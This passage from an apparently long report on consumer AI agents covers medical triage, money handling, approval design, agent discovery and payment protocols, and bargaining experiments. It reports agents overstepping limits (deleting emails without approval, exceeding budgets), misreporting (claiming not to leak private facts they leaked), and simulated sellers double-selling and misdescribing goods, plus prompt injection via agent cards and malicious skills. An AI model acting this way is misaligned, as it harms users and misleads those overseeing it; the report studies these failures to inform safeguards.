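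An agent must also judge how urgent a problem is. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health on this in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), using 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations. It recognized textbook emergencies such as strokes, but in 52% of the cases that needed emergency care it recommended something less urgent. For example, it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours for diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. Newer models may do better, but false reassurance is especially dangerous because it gives the user little reason to seek a second opinion.

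AI has done better where clinicians stayed in charge. Robert Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 patient visits at 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had AI Consult, a tool built on an OpenAI model that checks their notes in the background and warns them of possible mistakes. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI took part in the study. The result doesn't directly apply to patients at home, who have less medical knowledge to help them reject a bad suggestion.

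Even medically sound advice can serve somebody other than the patient. Jenkins and colleagues describe an agent that prompts a person to stand up. The agent is acting in her interest if it prompts her because her vital signs suggest a health risk. But an insurer might have set the goal so that she complies with its activity rules. The wording and timing of the prompt could be the same in both cases, so she couldn't tell from the message alone whose interest it served. She might find out if she sprained her ankle, because an agent working for her should stop prompting her, while one with the insurer's target might continue until she met it.

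### Money

An agent needs only permission to read bank transactions to draw up a budget. It needs more authority to cancel a subscription, dispute a charge, switch providers or invest. UK open banking rules treat services that read account data separately from services that start payments. An agent that logs in with its user's own password can often do both.

Rocket Money, an American budgeting app, already finds recurring charges and cancels unwanted subscriptions for paying members. The hard part is knowing which subscriptions are unwanted. A $2 monthly charge for cloud storage that nobody has opened in a year could be paying for the only copy of the family photos. If an agent mistakes a forgotten purchase for fraud, it may make a false claim in its user's name. An agent that switches its user to a cheaper insurer could leave them without cover for a week. In each case, the agent may carry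 out every step correctly and still do harm because it doesn't know something its user knows.

Companies' claims about such services deserve some suspicion. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that in 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission took action against DoNotPay for exaggerating what its "AI lawyer" could do.

Financial advice can go wrong when the user's question contains a mistake. In 2025 the British consumer organization Which? asked several chatbots how to invest an annual allowance of £25,000 in an ISA, a tax-free savings account. The real allowance was £20,000, but ChatGPT and Copilot did not point this out. A user who only reads the advice may notice the error before moving any money, but an agent with access to her bank might already have tried to make the deposit.

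Robo-advisers such as Betterment have invested clients' money without approval for each trade for more than a decade, but they follow set rules and mostly buy diversified funds. Language models have had far more freedom in some experiments. In October 2025 the company Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives in a contest called Alpha Arena, which ran for just over two weeks. Qwen3 Max gained about 22% and DeepSeek's model about 5%, while the other four lost between roughly 30% and 63%. One short contest in a volatile market is no basis for ranking the models, and all six are now out of date. But the losses give an idea of what can happen to an account when an agent is free to make large, leveraged bets.

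Shopping agents can also spend money, usually within narrower limits, as with OpenAI's Wallet. Since April 2025, Amazon's "Buy for Me" has bought goods from other companies' websites while the customer stays in the Amazon app. Genasci Smith and colleagues discuss it mainly for its conflicts of interest. The next section covers how an agent proves to a shop that it may pay.

### Matching permission to the possible loss

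How much freedom an agent should have depends largely on whether its user can undo what it does.

| Action | Can the user undo it? | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a message or fill a basket | Yes, by discarding it | None |
| Book an appointment | Usually, until the cancellation deadline | Notice to the user |
| Buy a returnable product | Mostly, at the cost of postage and time | Spending limit |
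| Cancel a subscription or insurance policy | Sometimes, perhaps at a higher price | Approval |
| Transfer money to a stranger | Rarely | Approval with a fingerprint or password |
| Change a medicine dose | Only for future doses | Confirmation from a clinician |
| Disclose a diagnosis | No | No access unless the task needs it |

Whether a user can undo an agent's purchase or cancellation depends on the details of the transaction. The user can return a washing machine until somebody installs it, and may be unable to get a cancelled phone plan back because the company no longer sells it. A later section discusses who is legally required to pay when the user can't recover the money.

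A spending limit has to cover the total as well as each purchase. With a limit of $50 per purchase and no daily cap, an agent stuck in a loop could make 40 purchases overnight and spend $2,000. A separate credential can enforce both limits. The woman with the broken washing machine could give her agent a virtual card number that works once, at one shop, for up to $500, and expires on Friday. If the agent tried to spend more, the card issuer would decline the payment regardless of the model's output.

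Many accounts have nothing like this card. An agent usually logs in as its user, so a hospital or bank can't tell the two apart. The hospital then can't refuse a request that goes beyond what the user authorized. Genasci Smith and colleagues recommend short-lived credentials for a single task, which would let the hospital check who the user is, who runs the agent and what the agent may do. This matters most for data, because an agent that needs one vaccination date may have a login that opens the entire medical record, and a spending limit doesn't restrict what it can read.

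Approval steps also work better when software outside the model enforces them. In February 2026 an AI security researcher at Meta told her OpenClaw agent to suggest emails for deletion and wait for her approval, but it deleted emails without waiting. By her account, her inbox was so large that the software had to condense the conversation and lost her instruction. If the agent's login had allowed it to label emails but not delete them, it could not have deleted any, even after the instruction was lost.

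The obvious objection to approval requests is that people get tired of them, so unnecessary requests make the necessary ones less effective. Jenkins and colleagues compare approval steps to cookie banners, which taught people to click without reading. As a rough calculation, let *p* be the chance that the agent is about to make a mistake, *q* the chance that the user would catch it, *L* the loss she couldn't recover and *c* the cost of interrupting her. An approval request is worthwhile if *p* × *q* × *L* is greater than *c*. Suppose the agent errs 1% of the time and an interruption costs 50 cents' worth of attention. If the user catches 90% of mistakes, the agent should ask whenever more than about $56 is at stake. If constant requests have tired her so much that she catches only 10%, the threshold rises to $500.

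Data from coding agents suggest that people stop approving each step over time. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that new users of Claude Code let it work without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Many seem to have switched from approving each step to watching and interrupting when needed. People can't supervise an agent this way if it pays their bills while they sleep.

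An agent could instead ask for approval less often. AI Consult, the tool in the Nairobi clinics, marked its findings green, yellow or red, and required clinicians to look only at the red ones. Genasci Smith and colleagues would require consent only for certain high-stakes actions or in sensitive areas such as financial services. Jenkins and colleagues suggest that an agent could learn what its user wants and ask when it departs from the expected path, though they leave the right threshold open. For the most sensitive decisions, they would replace the yes-or-no button with authentication, which is harder to do by reflex.

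The agent shouldn't be the only judge of when to ask for approval, because it may not notice its own mistake. Ordinary software can apply a rule such as "ask before paying anyone new" without relying on the model's judgement. The approval screen should also show the actual recipient, amount and data rather than the agent's summary, because the agents that Shahriar and colleagues tested often leaked a private fact and then reported that they hadn't.

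## How do agents find, check and pay services they have never dealt with?

Suppose the woman strains her back while moving her new washing machine. She asks her agent to find a physiotherapist within three miles of home who takes her insurance and has an opening after 5 p.m. this week, then book a first visit and pay her share of the bill, up to $60. Her agent has never dealt with any of the local clinics. It has to find them, rule out impostors, agree on a time with one clinic and pay without going over her limit.

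Few clinics could take part in a booking like this today. The clinics and the insurer in this example are fictional, but the message and payment formats come from published specifications.

### Booking a physiotherapist

The agent starts with a directory of other agents. It searches for agents that book physiotherapy appointments within three miles, with times after 5 p.m. It leaves out her name, her injury and her policy number, because the directory doesn't need them. The directory returns three candidates, each with an agent card. One of the cards, slightly shortened, looks like this:

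```json
{
  "name": "Harbour Street Physiotherapy bookings",
  "description": "Books, moves and cancels appointments.",
  "provider": { "organization": "Harbour Street Physiotherapy" },
  "version": "1.2.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [{
    "url": "agent.harbourphysio.example:443",
    "protocolBinding": "GRPC",
    "protocolVersion": "1.0"
  }],
  "capabilities": { "streaming": false, "pushNotifications": true },
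  "skills": [{
    "id": "book-visit",
    "name": "Book a visit",
    "tags": ["physiotherapy", "appointments"],
    "examples": ["First visit for back pain, Thursday after 5 pm"]
  }],
  "signatures": [{ "protected": "eyJhbGci...", "signature": "Qx7cR2..." }]
}
```

The `supportedInterfaces` field gives the address for messages and the format to use. The `skills` field is free text. The developer guide *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) compares the examples in this field to product copy, because other agents read them when deciding where to send work. The signature covers every other field on the card, so it no longer matches if someone changes the address after the clinic has signed.

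All three cards have valid signatures, but an impostor can sign a card with its own key, so the agent looks up each clinic in the insurer's list of providers. It reaches that list through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to tools and data.

| Candidate | Signature | Insurer's list |
|---|---|---|
| Harbour Street Physiotherapy | Valid | Lists the clinic at the same web domain |
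| Harbour St Physio | Valid | Has no clinic at that domain |
| Eastside Sports Clinic | Valid | Shows that the clinic left the network in June |

The agent chooses the first clinic and sends it a message in the Agent2Agent (A2A) format, asking for an evening visit and naming her insurer. The clinic's agent opens a *task*, a job with its own number and a state that both sides can follow. The state is "working" at first. It changes to "input required" when the clinic's agent offers Thursday at 5:20 or 6:10 and asks whether she has a referral. Her agent checks her calendar, takes 5:20 and replies that her plan doesn't require a referral.

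The state then changes to "authorization required" because the clinic wants to confirm her coverage. This change doesn't itself give the clinic's agent permission to do anything. She approves the check on the insurer's login page. A2A recommends a separate channel for credentials because, as Ghumare explains, every agent in a chain can read what passes along it.

The clinic holds the appointment and sends a signed checkout stating what it is selling and the price. Her share is $40. Her agent pays through the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, requires an agent to have *mandates*, signed documents that authorize a purchase and its payment.

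She signed two *open* mandates when she made the request, so that she wouldn't have to be present for the payment. Her phone showed the limits (one physiotherapy visit, up to $60, from her debit card, by Friday), and she approved them with her fingerprint. AP2 requires this approval screen to run on ordinary software with no language model, so a compromised agent can't show her one set of limits and have her sign another. The mandates also contain her agent's public key, so a thief who copied them couldn't use them without the matching private key.

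The payment then follows the steps in AP2's *Flow Examples*:

1. Her agent writes two *closed* mandates, one for the booking and one for the $40, and signs them with its own key. Both are tied to a hash of the clinic's checkout, a short code that changes if anyone alters the checkout.
2. It sends the payment mandates to her wallet provider, which checks the $40 against her limits and returns a payment token for this purchase.
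3. It sends the token and the checkout mandates to the clinic, which compares them with its own checkout and with her limits.
4. The clinic's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout and takes the money.
5. The processor signs a payment receipt, and the clinic signs a checkout receipt.

If the clinic had raised the price to $75, the wallet provider would have refused. If the clinic couldn't tell whether the booking met one of her limits, it could return an error, and she would have to approve the purchase herself. From the two receipts, her agent could show her a summary like this:

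```text
Paid:         $40.00 to Harbour Street Physiotherapy
For:          First visit, Thursday 5:20 pm
Authority:    Your approval on Monday, limit $60
Checkout:     7c1e...09af
Signed by:    The clinic and its payment processor
```

In a dispute, the mandates and receipts are evidence of what she allowed and what the clinic sold, but not of whether she received the treatment for her back. AP2 leaves the process for resolving disputes to others.

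Under the AP2 specification, an agent may not present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one, which should stop it from spending the same $60 twice. But the specification also treats the agent as a potential attacker, so a wallet provider would be wise to keep its own record of the mandates it has honoured.

### How finished each layer is

| Layer | Role in the booking | Main standard | State in late 2026 |
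|---|---|---|---|
| Tool connection | Consults the insurer's list | MCP | Widely used, with a major revision in July |
| Messages between agents | Arranges the appointment | A2A | Stable version since March |
| Naming and directories | Finds the three clinics | None | Drafts, prototypes and private catalogs |
| Identity and delegation | Shows who runs an agent and whom it acts for | None shared by all | Signed cards in A2A, with wider standards in development |
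| Payment authorization | Limits and records the payment | AP2 | Version 0.2, with a successor in development |

MCP and A2A overlap less than they seem to. The woman's agent uses MCP to call the insurer's search as a tool, and A2A to give the clinic's agent a job without seeing that agent's tools, memory or plan. The clinic's agent may in turn use MCP to reach the appointment book.

The July revision of MCP was its largest since launch, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog. Servers used to have to keep track of a session that each agent opened. Each request now carries the details the server needs, so any of a company's machines can answer it (Model Context Protocol changelog). The new version also blocks an attack in which a malicious server gets an agent to hand over a login code meant for another service. Features will remain available for at least 12 months after they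 are formally deprecated, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP.

Google published A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reports that it moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that more than 150 organizations support the protocol. In one of its examples, Huawei's phone assistant, Celia, uses A2A to pass long tasks to agents inside apps. WeChat is connecting to Huawei's and other phone makers' assistants in the same way. These companies arranged their connections in advance, so the examples show that A2A can carry messages at scale but don't test whether an agent can safely hire another it has never dealt with.

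To use unfamiliar services, agents also need shared standards for directories, identity and delegation, which are the least finished layers. A2A has no standard registry and no fixed vocabulary for skills. In April, the FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry group behind passkeys, announced a working group on how agents should authenticate themselves. It is also developing payment standards based on AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. FIDO's chief technology officer, Nishant Kaushik, says AP2 covers how a user's intent is created and shared, while Verifiable Intent turns the user's authorization into evidence that banks and merchants can check for themselves. According to the FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*, both efforts are still in development.

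### Ways to find an unknown agent

An agent that already knows a clinic's web domain can easily find the clinic's A2A card, because these cards are stored at a fixed path on the domain. The IETF draft proposal *Agent Identity and Discovery (AID)* would instead put the address of the clinic's agent in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates domain names into network addresses. Neither method helps an agent that doesn't know which clinics exist.

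Sometimes another organization can supply the domains. The woman's agent could have started with the insurer's list and fetched a card from each clinic on it. That would have been safer than an open search, since the impostor isn't on the list. Similar lists exist for many errands, such as a city's register of licensed electricians. For errands without one, designers have proposed three main ways to search.

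| Design | How an agent searches | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central registry | It asks one directory that holds every listing | One search covers everything, and one operator can remove a fraud | The operator can exclude or favour anyone and sees every query |
| Federated registries | It asks a service that combines many directories | Clinics and users have a choice of operator | Frauds can register wherever the checks are weakest |
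| Broadcast or peer-to-peer | It asks agents it knows, which may pass the question on | No single operator can shut anyone out | It may miss good matches, and strangers see the query |

Broadcasting is a poor choice for health errands. If each agent passes a question to four others for five rounds, the question reaches up to 1,364 agents. A request for "back pain, Thursday evening, near Harbour Street" would reveal something about the woman to all of them. With a central registry, only the operator would see the request, but the operator could also record everything else she looks for. Agents could reduce the problem by searching in broad terms and filtering the results themselves.

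Unless agents can tell which registry listed a service, a federation of registries can check services only as well as its least strict member does. If one registry inspects a clinic's licence and another accepts anyone with an email address, an impostor will register with the second. Directories can also hold outdated copies of one another's listings, so a clinic that closes in May might still be listed in June.

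In the early 2000s, companies described their web services in formal files and published them in registries for others to find. IBM, Microsoft and SAP ran a public registry until 2006. *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* (Beheshti, Chang and colleagues, 2026) argues that today's agents are a step back from those services, because they advertise their abilities in natural language that nobody has verified and that commits them to nothing. A formal file could specify which inputs a booking service accepted but, like a natural-language description, couldn't show that the service was any good.

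### A root, registries and resolvers

*A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a federated design modelled on DNS. Several of the team work at the China Internet Network Information Center, which runs the .cn domain. In their design, a *root* lists trusted registries but not agents. Each *registry* checks and lists agents. *Resolvers* copy the listings from the trusted registries and answer searches.

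An agent keeps its existing identifier and gets a longer name, made by normalizing that identifier and adding the registry's suffix. With the paper's example suffix, atiagent.cn, the clinic's agent would become harbourphysio.example.atiagent.cn. If the root detects that a registry is corrupt, it can instruct resolvers to stop trusting that suffix, but honest clinics registered there would then disappear from searches too.

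To register, the clinic's agent creates a key pair and sends the registry its public key, address and list of abilities. The registry asks the clinic to prove that it controls its domain by placing a code in the domain's DNS records. The registry then issues certificates, writes the registration to a public log and publishes the card. The log makes it harder for anyone to swap the certificate later without being noticed.

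An agent that finds the clinic can choose among three levels of checking. At the basic level, it verifies two certificates and opens an encrypted connection on which both sides prove their identity. At the enhanced level, it also checks the public log. The advanced level adds signed DNS records to confirm that the certificate belongs to the domain. A request for opening hours needs only the basic level, while a payment or a medical record could justify the advanced one.

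The researchers built a prototype called ATI and tested it with Alibaba Cloud's Qwen agent platform. On average, registration took 58 milliseconds and a search took 25 milliseconds, although the slowest 1% of searches took at least 165 milliseconds. The prototype handled more than 19,000 registrations and 29,000 searches per second. At that rate, it could register a billion agents in about 15 hours. Checking domains on the public internet would probably take longer, because a new DNS record can take minutes to become visible. But speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since a language model takes far more than 25 milliseconds to read the search results.

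Zhang and colleagues tested only speed and capacity. They didn't measure how often a search returned a suitable agent, or test whether the registry would accept a false listing. They acknowledge that a correctly registered agent can still give unsafe answers or misuse its tools.

### A signed credential for each ability

Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, want agents to back up their claimed abilities with signed credentials. A Global Agent Registry first issues each agent an identity card:

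*AIC = Sign(DID ‖ K ‖ S_max)*

*DID* is the agent's identifier, *K* is its public key, *S_max* is the largest set of permissions it may ever use, and ‖ means the registry joins the three before signing them. The card also ties the agent to its developer, its code, the person or company operating it, and the setting it runs in, so someone who stole the operator's login couldn't pass off different code as the original.

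Suppose the clinic's agent uses a booking skill from a scheduling company. The company signs a credential for the skill, and the woman's agent makes four checks before dealing with the clinic:

- The signature really comes from the scheduling company.
- The credential names this agent, so another agent hasn't copied it.
- The skill needs no permission outside the agent's *S_max*.
- The credential hasn't expired, and nobody has revoked it.

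The provider of an outside tool signs a similar credential for it. An agent can find other agents through the registry or through its peers, and it makes the same checks either way.

InterSAGE also limits how agents pass authority to one another. An agent that hires a helper can give it only permissions that it already has. The helper's authority can't outlast the hiring agent's, and revoking the hiring agent's card cancels the helper's. These rules prevent a helper from gaining new powers, but they don't limit combined spending. An agent with permission to spend $60 could authorize two helpers to spend $60 each, for a total of $120. A wallet provider or some other party would still have to keep a running total.

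When two agents work together, their shared session gets only the permissions that both hold and that the responding agent's policy allows:

*S_session = S_policy ∩ S_max(A) ∩ S_max(B)*

That rule is cautious, but taken literally, it would prevent the session from making the booking. Suppose the woman's agent may read her calendar and send messages, while the clinic's agent may send messages and edit the clinic's appointment book. The only permission they share is sending messages, so the clinic's agent would have to make the booking on its own authority, outside the session.

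InterSAGE is only a proposal so far, and Zou and colleagues leave speed tests, formal proofs and attempts to break it for later papers. At least the method for creating a shared secret needs that scrutiny. The two agents hash four values that they have just sent each other, so an eavesdropper who saw those values could compute the same secret. Its safety therefore depends on the encryption of the underlying connection. Everyone also has to trust the registry, and the researchers say a compromise of it would be catastrophic.

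InterSAGE enforces technical permissions, such as access to files or the network, but not labels for an agent's field of expertise, which come from an open vocabulary. The clinic could use the credentials to prove that its agent has a genuine booking skill, but anyone could add the label "physiotherapy" to an agent.

### Who it is, whom it acts for and whether it is any good

A valid signature shows that whoever holds a particular key signed the card. If the key is tied to a web domain, the agent also learns that the signer controls the domain. To connect the domain to a real clinic, the agent still needs a source such as the insurer's list or a licensing board. The impostor in the example, Harbour St Physio, passed the signature check because it controls its own domain.

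Each side also needs to know that the other's agent has authority to act. The clinic needs to know that the woman sent the agent, or anyone could book in her name or ask about her treatment. She needs to know that the clinic's agent may commit the clinic to a price. A delegation credential can prove this authority if it names the principal and the agent's key, lists the permitted actions, gives an expiry date, and lets others check whether the principal has withdrawn it. AP2's open mandates provide much of this for payments. Permission to book appointments or see insurance records has no equally settled format.

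A delegation credential shows what the woman authorized, but not whether her agent understood her. If she wanted a specialist in back injuries and forgot to say so, the agent could use a valid credential to book the wrong physiotherapist.

A digital signature can show who made a statement about a physiotherapist, but not that the physiotherapist is good, so the agent still has to decide how much the signer knows. A licensing board could sign a statement that someone holds a current licence, which would rule out people with no training. A hospital could sign a record of patients' results, though a clinic that accepts only easy cases would look better than it is. The agent's best evidence may be the patient's own report after two or three visits.

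### False listings, fake ratings and ranking

An impostor can copy a trusted card and change only the address. The copied signature then fails because it no longer matches the card, but the impostor can sign the altered card with its own key. This deceives any agent that checks whether the signature is valid but not who signed it. A card's description can also contain a prompt injection.

Directories of agent skills have already had problems with bad listings. Zou and colleagues cite the ClawHavoc attack, which involved more than 824 malicious skills, and a finding by Cisco that 26% of the skills it analysed had security vulnerabilities. Signed credentials would make it easier to trace a malicious skill to its publisher and revoke it. But unless the registry reviewed each version, someone could still enrol as a new publisher with a harmless skill and add malicious code in an update.

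Honest listings can be wrong too. In 2018 the US agency that runs Medicare reported errors in nearly half of the provider locations it checked in private Medicare insurers' online directories. Some listed doctors didn't work at the location, and others weren't accepting new patients. An insurer's signature on these entries wouldn't make them more accurate. Even after the woman's agent finds the clinic on her insurer's list, it should ask the clinic to confirm her coverage before paying.

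Ratings are easy to fake when new identities are easy to create. Suppose a clinic has 20 honest ratings that average 3.5 stars. If it creates 30 fake patients who each give it five stars, its average rises to 4.4. A registry could accept ratings only from people with a payment receipt, but the clinic could pay itself. It would get the money back, minus card fees of perhaps 3% plus 30 cents per payment. At $40 a visit, 30 fake ratings would cost about $45.

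Receipts are more useful if the registry also checks that the payers are different people with no ties to the clinic. That is harder without collecting a list of who sees which physiotherapist. A clinic with bad ratings can also start again under a new domain, which costs a few dollars a year. An agent could treat clinics with no history cautiously, but then honest new clinics would struggle to get their first patients.

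As with web search, an agent may never see a clinic that ranks too low, even if every listing is genuine. ATI's resolvers remove expired, revoked and untrusted agents, but Zhang and colleagues set no rule for ordering the rest. A resolver could rank clinics by distance or sell the top places. Several resolvers can copy the same registries, so an agent could query two resolvers and look for clinics that one leaves out.

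An agent can also request every match and sort the list itself. That would be practical for physiotherapists within three miles of home, but not for every seller of washing machines. The agent should sort by facts it can check, such as distance, price and insurance coverage, because the clinics write their own descriptions.

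## How well do agents buy and bargain for people?

Once an agent has found several genuine sellers, it must choose one and, if the price is negotiable, bargain. In two large experiments, AI agents acted for both buyers and sellers. In Project Deal, agents traded Anthropic employees' real belongings, and people represented by a weaker model got worse prices without noticing. In Magentic Marketplace, a simulation by Microsoft researchers, agents usually bought from the first business to make an offer.

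### Project Deal

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees in San Francisco let Claude trade on their behalf for a week in December 2025. Claude first interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain, and the answers shaped that agent's instructions. Each agent had $100 to spend, which its owner later received as a gift card, adjusted for purchases and sales. The agents posted listings and haggled on Slack in ordinary language. They never asked their owners for approval, and the owners couldn't step in.

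The researchers ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of using Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one of the four markets, an all-Opus one, was real, and participants didn't learn which until they had taken a survey. In the real market, agents listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees then met and swapped the goods.

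In the mixed markets, people completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. Items also seemed more likely to sell with Opus, by about seven percentage points, but this difference was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.057).

Anthropic compared prices for 44 items that sold in both mixed markets, once through an Opus agent and once through a Haiku agent. Opus agents got $3.64 more on average. This comparison didn't account for the buyer's model, so Anthropic also ran a regression on all 782 deals in the four markets, comparing sales of the same item and adjusting for both the buyer's and seller's models. By this estimate, Opus agents earned $2.68 more as sellers and paid $2.45 less as buyers.

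The regression implies an advantage of 12% to 13% of the average price, which was $20.05, whether the agent was buying or selling. Some of this advantage may come from finding better trading partners rather than from haggling, because the researchers randomized the models but the agents chose whom to deal with. The gap was sometimes much larger. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

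People rated the two models' deals as about equally fair, with averages of 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. With so few people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant, so the survey could have missed a modest preference. But the participants had seen the results of all four markets, while an ordinary user would see only one price and have even less chance of noticing a bad deal.

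Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had asked for about $26 more in their interviews. Once the researchers accounted for that, the difference shrank to about $1, which could be due to chance. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less. The agents could follow instructions about style, since one haggled throughout as an exasperated cowboy.

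Project Deal tested agents under favorable conditions. The participants were volunteers from one AI company who traded mostly cheap items with colleagues, and Anthropic sells the model that did better. So the 46% who said they would pay for such a service are a poor guide to wider demand. The short interviews also gave the agents incomplete information, and one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had.

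### What a stronger model is worth

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over electronics, vehicles and real estate, each playing both buyer and seller. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. When DeepSeek-R1 bargained with itself, the buyer got 6.1% off the retail price. With GPT-3.5 as the buyer, the discount fell to 3.0%.

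Using a weaker model cost sellers more than it cost buyers. Buyers with weaker models paid 1% to 2% more than buyers with DeepSeek-R1, while sellers with weaker models accepted prices 7% to 14% lower. Sellers' profits would fall by a larger percentage than their prices, because their costs stay the same. These percentages are calculated from total dollar amounts, so expensive real estate probably affects them most.

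Other research found that the user's instructions mattered more than the model. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for agents that would buy and sell a used Toyota Camry. Without a deal, the seller would trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer would pay a dealer $22,000, so each pair had $4,000 to divide. Participants earned more if their agents did better, and they could test their instructions as often as they liked.

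When agents bargained for people, the results varied at least as much as when people bargained for themselves. A numerical summary of the text of the agents' instructions explained 63% of the variation. Participants' personal characteristics explained about 17%, even though the agents didn't know these characteristics. Imas and colleagues wrote that using better models made "not much of a difference".

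| Study | Goods | Effect of a stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Employees' belongings | Sold for $2.68 more and bought for $2.45 less |
| Zhu and colleagues | Electronics, vehicles and real estate | Saved buyers 1–2% and avoided losses of 7–14% for sellers |
| Imas and colleagues | One used car | Little difference |

Differences in study design may explain much of the disagreement. In Project Deal, Claude interviewed everyone the same way, which probably evened out differences in how well people could instruct an agent. Anthropic also tested only whether an aggressive style helped, and a good bargaining plan involves much more than style. In the Camry experiment, the agents already had a partner and only had to settle a price, so a stronger model had fewer ways to help.

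A competition at MIT also suggests that an agent's instructions affect how well it negotiates. People from around the world wrote prompts for agents that MIT Sloan entered in a round-robin negotiating tournament. Warmth and dominance were consistently associated with the results, even though both sides were AI agents. The findings contradict the idea that being rude to a bot gets better results.

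If businesses can afford better agents than their customers can, the businesses could gain a little on every sale. A later section discusses how that might affect inequality.

### Broken budgets and double sales

Some agents agreed to pay more than their users had allowed. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget at a rate of 11.8%, compared with 2.7% for o3 and 0.4% for GPT-4o-mini. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an agent with a $500 budget that agreed to buy an iPhone for $900. A card limit would block that payment, but the seller might still believe they had a deal.

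Buyer agents with generous budgets tended to accept the seller's price as soon as they could afford it, and their average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller than that of buyers with tight budgets. Part of this gap arises because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price needs a discount to stay within it. But some agents also told the seller their budget and then paid more than the retail price. A user might do better to give the agent a target price and set the real maximum on the payment card.

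What an agent knows about the other side also affects how hard it bargains. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), agents that didn't know the other side's limit made much bolder opening offers. About two-thirds of these buyers opened with a price below the least the seller could accept, compared with 5% to 7% of agents that knew the limit. The agents that didn't know the limit then made larger concessions, but their final offers were still better for themselves. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that agents could usually work out what the other side wanted but failed to use that knowledge over several rounds. Opening offers and small accommodations influenced the deals more.

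Seller agents can also make promises they can't keep. In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) simulated second-hand markets in which 100 agents traded items from real eBay listings for 30 days. They then had each of five models in turn, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, run 20 of the agents for another week. Under ordinary instructions, all five tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer. Adding sales targets and deadlines made every model do this more often.

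With ordinary instructions, 15.4% of the deals that the tested sellers committed to went through even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than advertised. The share rose to 33.4% when agents were instructed to exploit other traders, and to 55.5% for GPT-5.4. Average earnings rose from $20 to $33 a week, mostly from selling items the agents never had. Asking an agent to cheat therefore had a much clearer effect than asking one to haggle hard did in Project Deal. A marketplace could prevent many double sales by reserving an item as soon as the seller accepts an offer. The simulated marketplace deliberately didn't do this. Catching a false description is harder because somebody has to inspect the item.

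### What agents choose from a list

Most shops don't haggle, so an agent shopping for a washing machine affects what its user pays mainly by choosing which one to buy. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested how agents choose in a mock online shop. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each saw eight products in two rows of four and had to pick one for a typical person. The researchers randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and badges to measure how each affected the choice.

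All three models preferred cheaper products with better ratings, but they also favored products in the top row. Claude Sonnet 4 was about five times as likely to choose a product in the middle of the top row as the same product in the bottom right corner. For a product that a model would otherwise choose 10% of the time, an "Overall Pick" badge raised the rate to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model, and a "Sponsored" label lowered it to 8% or 9%.

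The models almost always followed an explicit budget, color or brand requirement. They did worse when they had to notice a small advantage on their own. GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheapest of several otherwise identical products about 9% of the time when the price difference was small. Telling a model to prioritize price made it more sensitive to price and less influenced by badges, but it still favored products in certain positions.

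Sellers could exploit AI agents' buying habits. Allouah and colleagues had another model rewrite one product's description without inventing features. Three-quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, but one raised a mousepad's share of GPT-4.1's purchases by 21.8 percentage points. Such gains may not last, because updates can change which products a model favors. After one update, Gemini 2.5 Flash switched from favoring products in the bottom row to favoring those in the top row.

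Newer models still differ widely in what they buy. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) gave 28 models the same choices between New York hotels. GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393. The more expensive rooms may have been better, so neither model was necessarily wrong. But the user's bill would depend on a preference the user never stated.

Two versions of the same model can also weigh price and reviews differently. GPT-5.4 valued an extra point on a ten-point review scale at $107 a night, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano valued it at $500. Someone who switched to the smaller model to save money could end up paying more for hotels.

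### Magentic Marketplace

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents searched for businesses, talked to the businesses' agents and paid. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all fictional. The businesses were Mexican restaurants in some experiments and building contractors in others. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating.

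The researchers calculated each customer's benefit from a purchase as:

*U = V × F − P*

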